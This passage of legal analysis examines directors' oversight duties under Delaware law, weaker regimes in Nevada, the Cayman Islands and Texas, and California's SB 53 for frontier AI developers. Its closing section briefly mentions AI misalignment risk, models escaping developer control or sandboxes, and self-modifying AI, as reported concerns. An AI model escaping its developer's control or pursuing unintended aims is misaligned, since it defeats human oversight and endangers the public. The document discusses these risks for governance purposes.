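The directors did not confer about the crash until 23 November, more than three weeks after it happened, on an optional conference call. By then, newspapers had reported that Boeing had not told pilots about the software. The chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, assured the board that the aircraft was safe, and the directors accepted his word. In February 2019 they decided to postpone any internal investigation until regulators had finished theirs. Zurn thought it reasonable to infer that they had treated the crash mainly as a problem for Boeing's reputation and production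 schedule.

She also relied on what Boeing said after the second crash. The lead independent director, David Calhoun, told reporters that the board had met very quickly after the Lion Air crash, but the company's records did not support his claim. A court may infer that people who misdescribe their oversight knew it had been inadequate.

At trial, the directors could have pointed out that Muilenburg knew far more about aircraft than they did and that the FAA had not grounded the MAX. Their decision to accept his assurances might then have looked careless but honest. The court never had to choose between that explanation and Zurn's inference.

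### Safety itself, or the law on safety?

*Marchand* and *Boeing* both concern dangerous products, and both opinions mention safety more often than law. One could read them as requiring boards to monitor anything central to the business that might kill people, whether or not it is illegal. On a narrower reading, the duty applies to safety only because food and aviation law make safety a legal obligation.

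Blue Bell's case cannot settle whether the rule reaches lawful but gravely dangerous conduct, because selling contaminated ice cream is illegal. Federal law forbids the sale of adulterated food, however carefully the company made it. In 2020 Blue Bell pleaded guilty to two charges of distributing adulterated food and agreed to pay $19.35 million in criminal penalties and a related civil settlement.

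Boeing is a better test, since the FAA had certified the MAX in 2017. Zurn held that apparent compliance with a regulator's requirements does not prove that the board has done its job. Her ruling did not depend on the directors having ignored a particular aviation rule. The months between the crashes seem to support the broader reading even more. The FAA ordered airlines to give pilots new instructions but let the aircraft keep flying, although its analysts had estimated that without a fix the fleet could suffer about fifteen fatal crashes over its lifetime. Airlines could lawfully fly the MAX in that period, but Zurn still faulted the board for its passivity.

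But the aircraft's legality was open to question despite its certificate. In January 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the software while the agency was deciding what training the MAX required. The company agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to resolve a federal charge of conspiracy to defraud the United States. Even after certification, Boeing had to report certain defects to the FAA, which could order it to correct an unsafe design. A board that monitored safety properly would have been better placed to discover both the dangerous software and the deception.

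Zurn noted that aircraft safety was both central to Boeing's business and subject to outside regulation. Bubb and Cohen place *Boeing* among cases about regulatory obligations, alongside food safety and drug approval. They find that courts generally require a violation of law before holding directors liable for poor oversight. They trace this to the requirement of bad faith, because directors can consciously disregard only an obligation that exists, and the law supplies one. If an activity is lawful, directors decide which of its risks to accept, and it is harder to identify a duty they have ignored.

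The narrower reading is therefore the safer guide to what a Delaware court would do, although Zurn did not require the shareholders to show that each danger the board overlooked broke a particular rule. Once the law regulates a danger that is central to the company, the board seems obliged to monitor the danger itself. Directors who rely only on a certificate or a clean inspection may fall short even if the paperwork is accurate.

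This qualification extends the duty somewhat beyond known violations, but only in regulated fields. Suppose a chemical company's process could kill thousands of people and no safety law applied to it. The directors would have no certificate to cite in their defense, but shareholders also could not cite a legal obligation. Neither *Marchand* nor *Boeing* decides that case, which is closer to the position of AI developers whose most dangerous work is not covered by any specific law.

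### Settlements and survival rates

Strine and Zurn decided only that the complaints described a breach of duty well enough for the shareholders to demand documents and question witnesses. Both cases then settled, so no court decided whether the allegations of breach were true.

The Blue Bell defendants settled in 2020 for $60 million. Boeing's directors agreed in November 2021 to settle for $237.5 million. Their insurers paid the money to Boeing, and the directors admitted no wrongdoing. Boeing also agreed to appoint another director with experience in aviation, engineering or product safety, and to create an ombudsman's office where employees could raise concerns.

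The settlement recovered a little over 1% of the roughly $20 billion that Boeing estimated the grounding had cost it. Zurn acknowledged that the people killed and their families were the primary victims, but the families received nothing from the suit.

Insurance gives both sides a strong reason to settle. Directors' liability policies exclude deliberate wrongdoing, but the exclusion typically applies only after a court has made a final finding of it. Shareholders who win at trial may therefore have to collect from the directors personally, whereas insurers can pay for a settlement. Facebook's directors settled an oversight suit over users' privacy in July 2025, on the second day of the trial. Rulings on complaints thus show how strict the duty is after *Marchand* more clearly than any judgment about what directors actually did.

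More of these oversight complaints now survive a motion to dismiss. By Pollman's account, only a handful had done so before 2019. At least seven did between June 2019 and May 2023. Besides Blue Bell, Boeing and Facebook, they concerned Clovis Oncology, which allegedly misreported the results of a cancer drug trial; Kandi, a Chinese vehicle maker with unreliable accounts; AmerisourceBergen, a drug wholesaler whose subsidiary sold contaminated syringes; and Walmart, over its opioid sales. Shapira attributes the change to judges scrutinizing boards more closely and shareholders having better access to company records.

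Seven successes in four years are many more than before, but they do not give a survival rate, because shareholders also began to file many more suits. In a 2022 decision that Shapira quotes, a Chancery judge wrote that oversight claims had "bloomed like dandelions after a warm spring rain". A survival rate would have to count every suit filed, including those settled or dropped before any ruling. The odds for an individual claim may therefore have improved much less than the number of well-known successes suggests. *McDonald's* also shows that directors can still win early if they responded to the warnings they received.

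## Citigroup and SolarWinds: large risks that broke no law

Blue Bell's and Boeing's directors allegedly failed to monitor dangers that federal law regulates. Shareholders have also tried to hold directors liable for failing to monitor lawful risks, but in Delaware they have so far lost. The leading cases concern Citigroup, which lost billions of dollars on mortgages, and SolarWinds, whose software Russian hackers used to get into American government agencies.

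### Citigroup's mortgage losses

In November 2007 Citigroup estimated that it had about $55 billion of direct exposure to subprime mortgages, which are home loans to borrowers with weak credit. Much of this came from pools of mortgage-backed securities that the bank had put together. It sold investors rights to the income from these pools, and in some cases promised to buy those rights back at the original price. When house prices fell and borrowers defaulted, Citigroup bore much of the loss. In January 2008 it announced an $18.1 billion write-down and a quarterly loss of $9.83 billion.

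Shareholders brought derivative suits against Citigroup's directors and officers. Chandler (2009), in *In re Citigroup Inc. Shareholder Derivative Litigation*, dismissed every claim except the claim that the board had wasted company money on a parting package for the chief executive, Charles Prince.

The shareholders said the directors had ignored red flags. They cited a 2005 warning by the economist Paul Krugman about a housing bubble, the bankruptcies of subprime lenders, the downgrading of mortgage bonds in July 2007 and the failure of two Bear Stearns hedge funds weeks later. These were all public signs of trouble in the mortgage market, and none suggested wrongdoing inside Citigroup. The shareholders also said some directors should have been especially alert because they were on the board when Citigroup allegedly helped the energy company Enron hide its true finances. Chandler saw no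 connection between Enron and subprime mortgages.

Citigroup also had a system for monitoring risk. A board committee responsible for discussing the bank's major credit and market risks with managers met eleven times in 2006 and twelve in 2007. The shareholders did not explain what was wrong with this system. Chandler thought they were inferring from the size of the loss that the directors must have breached their duty, on the assumption that a good system would have prevented the loss.

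### Business risk as "fundamentally different"

Bubb and Cohen point out that Chandler could have rested his decision on the complaint, which alleged too little to show bad faith even if the oversight duty covered business risk as fully as it covers crime. Instead he distinguished the two, writing that directors must have systems that would alert them to fraud or crime in the company, but that a similar duty to monitor business risk would be "fundamentally different". Citigroup was in the business of taking risks, and a court that asked whether it had taken too many would be reviewing decisions that the business judgment rule protects.

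He contrasted the case with a recent one about the insurer AIG, whose shareholders had alleged fraud by senior managers so widespread that the court thought the facts supported the term "criminal organization". Fraud is illegal on any scale, whereas Citigroup could lawfully invest in mortgages, and its shareholders complained that it had invested too much.

Chandler worried mainly about hindsight. Suppose a chemical company's board considers a new product that has a 95% chance of earning $10 million and a 5% chance of losing $100 million. The expected gain is $4.5 million, so a sensible board could well approve the product. But the cases that end up in court are the ones where the company lost the $100 million. A judge then has to work out whether the directors misjudged the odds or were just unlucky, which Chandler thought almost impossible.

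He wrote that shareholders might still succeed with such a claim "under some set of facts", and that directors act in bad faith if they consciously disregard an obligation to be reasonably informed about the business and its risks. Gentile and Christensen (2009) called this the first acknowledgement that Delaware law includes a duty to oversee business risk, but thought the ruling had made the duty extraordinarily difficult to enforce. Their law firm had represented Citigroup, which gave them a reason to read the ruling that way, but later cases have proved them right.

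### The attack on SolarWinds

SolarWinds sells software for managing computer networks, and its main product, Orion, needs access to its customers' systems. According to the shareholders' complaint, Russian hackers broke into the system SolarWinds used to build Orion, possibly as early as January 2019, and hid malicious code in its updates. The updates gave the hackers access to the systems of customers who installed them. SolarWinds said the attack affected up to 18,000 customers, and the complaint named the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security among the victims. The company discovered the attack in December 2020, and its shares lost almost 40% of their value.

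SolarWinds' full board had allegedly not discussed cybersecurity in the 26 months since the company sold shares to the public in October 2018. One board committee had received a briefing in February 2019, but a follow-up discussion planned for January 2020 never took place. One of the company's passwords was "solarwinds123" until at least November 2019, when an outsider alerted its technical staff. The shareholders did not allege that anyone had told the directors about the password.

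These facts resemble Blue Bell's. In *Construction Industry Laborers Pension Fund, et al. v. Mike Bingle, et al* (2022), Judge Sam Glasscock of the Delaware Court of Chancery agreed that cybersecurity is "mission critical" for companies that provide online services, but he dismissed the suit.

Glasscock found no credible allegation that SolarWinds had violated positive law. The shareholders relied on guidance that the Securities and Exchange Commission had issued in 2018, but it covered what companies must disclose to investors about cybersecurity, not how they must protect their networks. The New York Stock Exchange had also published a guide for directors, but the shareholders did not claim it was binding. Glasscock wrote that without a statute or regulation on the subject, deciding how much effort to put into keeping criminals out means weighing business risk, "the quintessential board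 function".

He also doubted that the directors were closely enough connected to the harm. In a 2021 suit over a data breach at Marriott, the Court of Chancery had said that the hotel company was the victim of a crime, not the perpetrator. The same was true of SolarWinds, whereas Blue Bell's listeria had come from its own plants.

Glasscock left both points undecided. He could imagine an "extreme hypothetical" in which directors would be liable over business risk alone, but he did not need to define it, because the complaint failed even if SolarWinds's directors had a duty to monitor cybersecurity. Two working board committees had charters that made them responsible for cybersecurity, and one of them had discussed it. He called the reporting "subpar", but did not treat it as the absence of a reporting system. The other directors should perhaps have noticed that the committees never reported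 back, but he attributed that to carelessness, which the company's exculpation clause covered.

In May 2023 the Delaware Supreme Court upheld the dismissal in a short order, *Construction Industry Laborers Pension Fund v. Mike Bingle*, for the reasons Glasscock had given. The court therefore did not settle whether directors can be liable for failing to monitor a purely business risk.

Boeing's board also had a committee that dealt with risk, but it did not help the directors. One reason is that its mandate omitted aircraft safety, while the charters at SolarWinds named cybersecurity. Bubb and Cohen see a legal reason as well. Courts expect a system aimed at the particular risk when a legal risk is central to the company, but accept a general risk committee for a business risk. If a statute had required SolarWinds to secure its updates, its directors would have found 26 months of silence much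 harder to defend.

### Warnings that directors may ignore

ProAssurance insures doctors and hospitals against malpractice claims. For decades it had mostly covered small practices, but in 2016 it took on TeamHealth, which employed more than 18,000 clinicians. TeamHealth's claims grew, and from 2018 the insurer's outside actuaries were more pessimistic about the account than its managers. By January 2020 the managers were describing the policy as "severely underpriced" in a presentation. The next month the company disclosed that its reserves for earlier years were $51.5 million too low because of the account.

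Will (2023) dismissed the shareholders' suit in *In re ProAssurance Corp. Stockholder Derivative Litigation*. The board had received regular reports on the account, and the only warnings in them were about business risk. "How (and whether) to respond was entirely within the directors' discretion," she wrote. If the board had been warned of lawbreaking, the directors would have had to respond, though they could still have decided how.

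That year the Court of Chancery also dismissed a claim by the scooter maker Segway against a former executive, Judy Cai. Bubb and Cohen report that the court found the alleged warnings were "generic financial matters" and not signs of fraud or another serious legal violation. Because Segway itself was suing, the court did not have to ask whether shareholders could sue on its behalf, and the claim failed on its merits as pleaded.

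Bubb and Cohen found in August 2026 that every claim of a missing reporting system to survive a motion to dismiss had involved legal compliance. No court has formally excluded business performance from the duty that Allen described in *Caremark*, and judges have repeatedly called the question open. But they have never let a claim about business performance proceed, so in practice shareholders need a legal violation.

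The pattern is slightly less conclusive than it looks, because the boards of Citigroup, SolarWinds and ProAssurance all had some way of monitoring the risk that hurt their companies. Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023, is a harder example. It had invested heavily in long-term bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise. While that risk was acute, the bank went eight months without a chief risk officer, and its directors had no experience of running a large bank. The Federal Reserve's review found no evidence that managers had told the full board that a key measure of interest-rate risk had exceeded its limits for years.

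Buying the bonds was lawful, and so was deciding how much to insure against a rise in rates. Bubb and Cohen therefore expect that a Delaware oversight claim would fail under *Citigroup*. If the same inattention had let employees commit fraud, shareholders could have had a case.

Shareholders might answer that failing to control such a risk is a compliance failure because banks are heavily regulated. Bubb and Cohen reject this because it would turn every risk at a regulated company into a legal one, and Citigroup was a regulated bank too. The line between legal risk and business risk is still awkward, since bank regulators supervise interest-rate risk much as the FAA supervises aircraft safety, and Boeing's directors could not rely on the FAA's approval of the 737 MAX. Perhaps the difference is that the law forbids unsafe aircraft but permits risky bond portfolios within broad limits.

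### Arguments over the line

The best argument for treating business risk differently from the risk of lawbreaking is the danger of judging in hindsight. When a company breaks the law, a judge can apply a statute that was in force before anything went wrong, but no similar standard sets how many mortgages a bank should hold. Warning signs can't serve as that standard because, as Chandler noted, people can find them after almost any decision that turns out badly.

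The line also protects directors' freedom to take risks. Chandler pointed out that a company can earn a higher return by accepting more risk. If shareholders could relabel a badly judged risk as a failure of oversight, exculpation clauses would lose much of their value.

Bubb and Cohen accept that hindsight is a problem but deny that it justifies this line. The law may prohibit certain conduct, but it does not specify what reports a board should ask for or how much it should spend on monitoring. Judges already review those choices in compliance cases. With a lawful risk, they could likewise ask whether anyone was responsible for watching it, whether the committee met and whether the directors read what they received, without deciding whether the company should have taken the risk.

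They add that courts once did something close to this. In 1995, a year before *Caremark*, the Court of Chancery said that directors could be liable for gross negligence in supervising managers, even if no one had broken the law. Federal courts can still apply that standard in cases over failed banks. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation sued over Silicon Valley Bank's collapse, and in October 2025 a federal judge refused to dismiss its claims of negligence and gross negligence. The judge treated the suit as a challenge to specific acts and omissions, not as an oversight claim, so the ruling only partly supports Bubb and Cohen.

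Their argument is convincing for a board that never asked about the company's main risk, because an empty post or a cancelled meeting looks much the same before a disaster as after it. It is less convincing when the board failed to discuss one risk among many. No board has time for every lawful risk, and after a disaster the one it missed seems obvious. A legal rule at least identifies some dangers in advance.

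### Lawful dangers to the public

In all of these Delaware cases, the shareholders sought to recover the company's own losses. Citigroup's shareholders sued over the bank's write-downs, not over the harm the financial crisis did to other people. ProAssurance had charged too little for insurance. The attack on SolarWinds hurt its customers, but criminals carried it out. Nobody accused these directors of choosing a lawful activity that endangered the public, so the judges had no reason to discuss such a case, and only some of their reasoning applies to it.

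Chandler's point about risk and return applies poorly to conduct that endangers people outside the company. Shareholders choose to invest, profit when a risk pays off, and can spread their money across many companies so that no single failure ruins them, so they have good reason to want directors to take risks. People who live next to a chemical plant may get nothing from its profits, and they cannot spread the risk of being killed. Shareholders also cannot lose more than their shares are worth, so directors who weigh risk against return on their behalf may leave out most of the danger.

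Glasscock's doubt about crimes by outsiders also does not apply when the company's own process is dangerous. It would apply if the danger were criminals misusing the company's product, which is one of the main worries about powerful AI models.

Plaintiffs must still prove bad faith, and a danger to outsiders does not clearly create a duty that directors could consciously disregard. Delaware judges are also wary of using derivative suits to protect the public. In a 2020 case that Bubb and Cohen discuss, Glasscock asked whether oversight liability should serve as a "blunt but useful tool to encourage good corporate citizenship", and left the question to academics. In 2026 Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick, who otherwise took a broad view of loyalty, wrote that "minimizing negative externalities" (the costs a company imposes on others) "is not the purpose of a derivative suit".

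Shareholders' most promising argument rests on the obligation Chandler mentioned, to be reasonably informed about the business and its risks. An accident that killed thousands of people would probably destroy the chemical company too, so the danger is also a business risk. Directors who suspected the danger and deliberately arranged never to hear about it might be the "extreme hypothetical" that Glasscock had in mind. No Delaware court has ruled on such a case. Even if shareholders won one, the ruling would cover only directors who had refused to find out. Will's reasoning in *ProAssurance* would still protect a board that knew of the danger and carried on.

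*The Caremark Rule and Board Level AI Risk Management*, from Harvard's Center for Ethics, suggests that AI could supply the extreme hypothetical, and cites *SolarWinds* as an example of a risk that is mission critical even though no law covers it. That goes further than Glasscock, who called cybersecurity mission critical but declined to decide whether directors could be liable for failing to oversee it.

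Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine*, on AI systems that rewrite their own code, takes a more cautious view of the case. Because Delaware courts have not made directors liable for failing to monitor pure business risk, it recommends that company lawyers present AI safety to the board as a matter of compliance and safety. This is sensible where a law applies, but calling a danger a compliance matter does not make it one if no law covers it. Even then, a written warning from the company's lawyer would make it harder for directors to claim later that they had not known about the danger.

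## Nevada and the Cayman Islands: choosing a weaker rule

Delaware courts' rulings on directors' duties bind only companies incorporated in Delaware. Under the internal affairs doctrine, the law of the place of incorporation governs relations among a company, its directors and its shareholders, wherever the company does business. American judges have also applied the doctrine to companies incorporated abroad, so Cayman Islands law can set the duties of directors who run a company from California.

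Laws on pollution, bribery and product safety apply where a company operates, wherever it is incorporated. A chemical company that moves its incorporation from Delaware to Nevada must still obey its discharge permit, but the move affects what its shareholders can do about directors who knowingly ignore the permit.

In *Havens for Corporate Lawbreaking*, Moon (2026) argues that some jurisdictions now attract companies by giving shareholders very little recourse. Nevada and the Cayman Islands still require a company to have a lawful purpose. But in his view they have dropped the oversight duty, and their procedural barriers make it very hard for shareholders to sue even over deliberate lawbreaking.

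### What the competition rewards

States earn fees from the companies they charter, and scholars have argued for decades about whether competition for those fees is healthy. William Cary claimed in 1974 that it caused a "race for the bottom", in which states favoured managers over shareholders. Ralph Winter replied in 1977 that badly managed companies do worse in the market, so states have a reason to offer laws that make companies more valuable. Both judged the competition by its effect on shareholders.

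Moon thinks this test misses lawbreaking, because illegal conduct can be profitable. Shareholders might choose a state that lets directors break the law, and that choice might raise the company's value. The people those laws protect have no vote on where the company incorporates.

The issue became more pressing in January 2024, when a Delaware judge struck down Elon Musk's pay package at Tesla, worth about $50 billion. Musk publicly advised companies never to incorporate in Delaware, and Tesla reincorporated in Texas that year. Tesla had hired a law professor, Anthony Casey, to study whether Delaware companies are valued more highly. He concluded that any premium was "non-existent or unknowable", which probably decided the matter for the board. A valuation study cannot show whether a move makes it easier for directors to get away with breaking safety law.

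### Nevada's liability standard

Section 78.138 of Nevada's statutes requires directors and officers to inform themselves before they decide, and to try honestly to serve the company's interests. Under subsection 3, courts presume that directors and officers have done so. Under subsection 7, they owe no damages unless that presumption is rebutted and they breached their fiduciary duties in a way that involved "intentional misconduct, fraud or a knowing violation of law".

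Delaware companies have to adopt an exculpation clause to protect their directors, but Nevada's protection is automatic unless a company's charter imposes stricter liability. Nevada's protection covers officers as fully as directors, even when the claim belongs to the company. Its exceptions, unlike Delaware's, do not include bad faith, which is the basis of the oversight duty.

### A Massey claim in Nevada

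If Massey Energy had been a Nevada corporation, the shareholders who accused its directors of knowingly breaking mine safety law would have struggled to get the company's internal records. A Delaware shareholder needs only a "credible basis" for suspecting wrongdoing, and Boeing's shareholders obtained more than 630,000 pages before they sued. Nevada Legislature's *NRS 78.257* (2021) gives inspection rights only to holders of at least 15% of the shares. According to Moon, publicly traded companies can refuse inspection if they give shareholders the reports that federal law requires. Massey's shareholders could have managed without the records better than most, because the company's guilty plea and thousands of federal citations were already public.

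They would then have had to rebut the presumption of good faith and prove a breach of duty. Moon thinks Nevada courts might find a breach only if the directors had enriched themselves, and he is unsure whether they would excuse lawbreaking that made the company money. That excuse would hardly have helped Massey's directors, because the disaster cost the company so much.

Finally, the shareholders would have had to show that the directors knew their conduct was wrongful. The Nevada Supreme Court set this requirement in *Chur* (2020), holding that gross negligence is not enough. It was then unclear whether breaking a regulation, as opposed to a statute, counted as violating the "law". *Nevada Supreme Court Finds Knowing Violation of Regulations May Constitute Breach* (Donahue 2025) reports that the court has since said it can, if the directors broke the regulation knowingly. The state's insurance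 commissioner, acting as receiver for an insurance company, wanted to accuse its directors of such violations, and the court held that the trial judge should have allowed it.

This later ruling makes Nevada look less lenient than Moon suggests. A claim against Massey's chief executive, Don Blankenship, might well have gone forward with the "run coal" memo as evidence. The independent directors would have been safer. Shareholders could still have accused them of knowingly letting the violations continue, because Nevada's standard covers a "failure to act". But directors who thought their new safety committee was working could have replied that they had not knowingly violated anything.

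### A Blue Bell claim in Nevada

In Nevada, the claim that Blue Bell's board had made no effort to monitor food safety would probably have failed. The shareholder relied on board minutes, but he would have needed 15% of the company's shares to inspect any records under section 78.257, and that section covers financial records, which need not include minutes.

Even with the minutes, he could not have shown that the outside directors knowingly sold contaminated ice cream, because they did not learn of the listeria until after the first recall. He would have had to argue that never asking about food safety was intentional misconduct. That is the nearest Nevada equivalent to the conscious disregard that Delaware treats as bad faith, but Moon thinks the statute does not allow it. According to Allen Matkins' *Unreasonableness Or Carelessness Is Insufficient To Prove Liability In Nevada*, a federal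 judge applying Nevada law said in 2025 that a jury might find a chief executive "unreasonable or careless", but that this would not be enough to establish liability.

The shareholder also could not have relied much on Delaware's case law, because Nevada's *NRS 78.012* provides that a director's failure to follow another jurisdiction's laws or judicial decisions does not indicate a breach of duty.

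His claim against the two managers, Paul Kruse and Greg Bridges, would have had a better chance. Selling contaminated food is illegal, so if he had proved that they knew it was happening, he would have shown a knowing violation of law.

### The Cayman Islands

Cayman directors must act in good faith in what they consider the company's best interests, but Moon finds no specific duty to watch for lawbreaking. A company can free its directors from liability for almost anything "except willful default or neglect, or fraud". It can also deny shareholders any access to its records, and shareholders need a court's permission to bring a derivative suit.

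Moon accepts that deliberate lawbreaking may be beyond a Cayman company's powers, which could let shareholders sue. But he points to *Winn v. Schafer* (2007), in which a shareholder of the insurer Scottish Re accused its directors and officers of ordering press releases and financial reports that violated American securities law. A federal court in New York, applying Cayman law, held that the claim required something close to self-dealing. By that standard, a Massey claim would also fail, because nobody accused Massey's directors of diverting the company's money to themselves.

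The *Research review* published by Cayman Finance, the islands' financial industry body, says the limits on derivative suits are meant partly to protect companies from unfounded litigation. It also quotes earlier work by Moon, who wrote that not all offshore rules are lax. Cayman law may, for example, give shareholders who object to the price offered in a merger better protection than Delaware law does. But such protections concern shareholders' money and do little to make a company obey the law.

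### How much shareholders' suits add

Moon gives three examples of companies whose shareholders have lost a way to hold directors to account. Twitter agreed in 2022 to pay $150 million over alleged privacy violations, and in 2023 it moved to Nevada and became X. Neuralink, Musk's brain implant company, moved to Nevada in 2024. Early that year, reports emerged that it had broken rules on transporting hazardous materials and that federal inspectors had found problems at its animal laboratory. Herbalife, a supplement maker based in California but incorporated in the Cayman Islands, paid more than $122 million in 2020 to resolve a case over bribes to Chinese officials.

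Herbalife's payment also shows that American prosecutors can pursue a company incorporated offshore. They can charge managers personally too. Blankenship went to prison under federal law, which would have applied to him wherever Massey had incorporated.

Moon replies that public enforcement alone deters too little. Directors know more than regulators about what their companies are doing, and they often benefit from profitable violations. The company pays the fines, which may barely affect the people who run it, and employees who break the law face little risk of detection. These are good reasons to give directors a duty of their own. But they don't show how much shareholders' suits add to deterrence, and even in Delaware directors rarely pay anything themselves.

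Some evidence also favours lenient rules. Ofer Eldar found in 2018 that Nevada's law increased the value of companies incorporated there, especially small ones with few institutional investors. Such companies may lose more from lawsuits than they gain. But his result does not refute Moon's objection, because profitable lawbreaking would also raise a company's value. Moon accepts that some lawbreaking does good, and cites Uber's defiance of restrictive taxi regulations. He wants directors to have at least a minimal duty to obey the law, without severe punishment for every violation.

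Moon also acknowledges that Nevada does not let companies waive liability for knowing violations. The word "haven" therefore fits Nevada's treatment of boards that fail to look for lawbreaking better than its treatment of directors who choose lawbreaking. However, shareholders without company records will often be unable to prove that directors made that choice.

Moon doesn't want Congress to take over corporate law, because he thinks competition among states has generally produced good rules and federal rules are hard to change. He proposes that prosecutors and regulators look more closely at companies incorporated in havens. Since 2017 the Department of Justice has published the factors it uses to judge a company's compliance programme, such as training, resources and the commitment of its leaders. Moon would add the place of incorporation as initial evidence of how seriously the company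 takes compliance. A company could respond by adopting stricter rules in its own bylaws.

The place of incorporation is weak evidence by itself, because companies move for many reasons. Tesla, for example, moved after a dispute about pay. The proposal also works only if there is a law to enforce. If a company's most dangerous activity is lawful, closer attention from prosecutors will not restrain it.

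### Where the leading AI developers are incorporated

Most of the leading American AI developers are incorporated in Delaware. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed in October before selling shares to the public, lists Delaware as its state of incorporation. OpenAI reorganised its business as a Delaware company in October 2025. Both are public benefit corporations, as Ortutay (2026) notes in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, so their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of people affected by the company's conduct. Google's parent, Alphabet, and Meta were ordinary Delaware corporations in 2025. Delaware's rule against knowing illegality and its oversight duty apply to all four companies while they remain incorporated there.

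Musk's AI company, xAI, is the exception. It was a Nevada corporation in January 2026, when it agreed to merge with SpaceX, his rocket company (SpaceX, *Agreement and Plan of Merger and Reorganization*, 2026). SpaceX has owned xAI, including X, since 2 February. Fortune (2026) reports that SpaceX moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas in 2024, so Texas law governs the duties of SpaceX's directors.

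SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains the Texas standard to investors. Courts presume that directors and officers acted in good faith, on an informed basis, in the company's interests and "in obedience to the law". Anyone suing them must rebut at least one of these presumptions and prove a breach of duty that involved fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of law or an act beyond the company's powers ("ultra vires").

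Texas's standard resembles Nevada's and would probably protect a board that merely failed to ask about safety just as well. Its reference to ultra vires acts could make it stricter. If Texas judges counted illegal acts as ultra vires, as courts once did, shareholders might not have to prove that directors knew they were breaking the law. But the legislature listed knowing violations separately, which suggests that it did not intend ultra vires acts to include illegal ones.

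Shareholders may never get to argue the point. A 2025 Texas statute, Senate Bill 29, narrowed their inspection rights and raised the standard for their complaints, according to The Texas Lawbook. It also lets a listed company require shareholders to hold a minimum stake, up to 3% of its stock, to bring a derivative suit. SpaceX chose the full 3%, worth about $53 billion at the price it expected for its June 2026 public offering. Shareholders can combine their holdings to reach the minimum, and a federal court has already enforced a similar requirement at another Texas company.

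SpaceX also expected Musk to hold about 82% of the votes after the offering, enough to elect the whole board. The board could still have the company sue a director, and a receiver could sue if the company failed. But a pension fund like the one that sued Facebook's directors could be unable to bring a derivative suit even with clear proof that SpaceX's directors had knowingly broken the law.

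## Frontier AI developers: which dangers the law forbids and which it does not

Delaware's rule against knowingly breaking the law restrains a dangerous activity only if some law forbids it. The laws for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, mostly require them to plan for a catastrophe and report honestly on the risk. The American laws set no limit on how large a risk a developer may take.

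### Who thinks the work is dangerous

Some of the gravest warnings come from inside the companies. Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's research on alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend. In September 2026, his personal estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade was above 10%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81*. He judged current models to be low-risk, so his estimate mainly concerns systems that companies have not built yet.

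Anthropic similarly concluded that, as of July 2026, its existing models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, which means pursuing aims their developer did not intend. METR, which evaluates AI models, reviewed that conclusion in October 2026. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were still limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". If METR is right, the risk will rise as models improve unless the safeguards improve too.

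Nobody can calculate these risks from past AI catastrophes, so estimates rest on judgment, and directors may honestly prefer the lower ones. But directors who have heard a high estimate from one of their own senior staff can't easily say later that nobody warned them.

### California's SB 53

The main American law in force is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. Its text, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The definition covers such harm only if the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime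 without meaningful human oversight, or escapes the control of its developer or user.

SB 53 does not forbid developers from taking such risks. It requires those with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework explaining how they test for dangerous capabilities, what safeguards they apply, and how they review the tests and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively themselves. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new frontier model and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally.

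California's SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, although a reasonable statement made in good faith is not a violation. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. The law does not give officials the power to stop a release.

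Besides paperwork, SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with its own framework. Suppose a company promises in its framework not to release a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon until outside experts have tested the model's safeguards. Releasing the model without that test would break California law, even though no statute requires the test. SB 53 has therefore made some voluntary promises legally binding, and directors may not knowingly have the company break them.

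But the developer writes these promises and can rewrite them. SB 53 requires it only to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if they approached certain danger limits (cited in KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*). An AI developer can lawfully loosen an inconvenient framework if it does so openly before departing from it, which Massey Energy could not do with the rules on rock dust.

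The legislature said that safety would depend partly on developers "taking due care", but it put those words in its statement of intent, not among the duties it imposed. SB 53 also leaves other law in place, so a developer that files every required document could still be liable for negligence.

### Models below the threshold

SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes.

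On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company had used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier. He also wrote that better algorithms had contributed more than computing power to the growth in models' capabilities in recent years.

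If Kaplan counted operations as SB 53 does, those models fall outside most of the law. Anthropic would not have to publish risk summaries for them or cover them in its framework, and SB 53 would only encourage it to report incidents involving them. The law's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk also applies only to frontier models, although a false statement might break other laws, such as those protecting investors.

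Anthropic probably remains covered, because training a single frontier model is enough to make a company a frontier developer, and Kaplan wrote about most models, not all. If so, SB 53's whistleblower protections apply to it, and they use a broader definition of catastrophic risk that includes dangers from general-purpose models of any size. A large developer must let employees who work on these risks report serious dangers anonymously. At least once a quarter, it must pass the reports to its directors and officers, except any accused of wrongdoing in a report. Directors could therefore receive a written warning about a powerful model that the rest of SB 53 does not cover.

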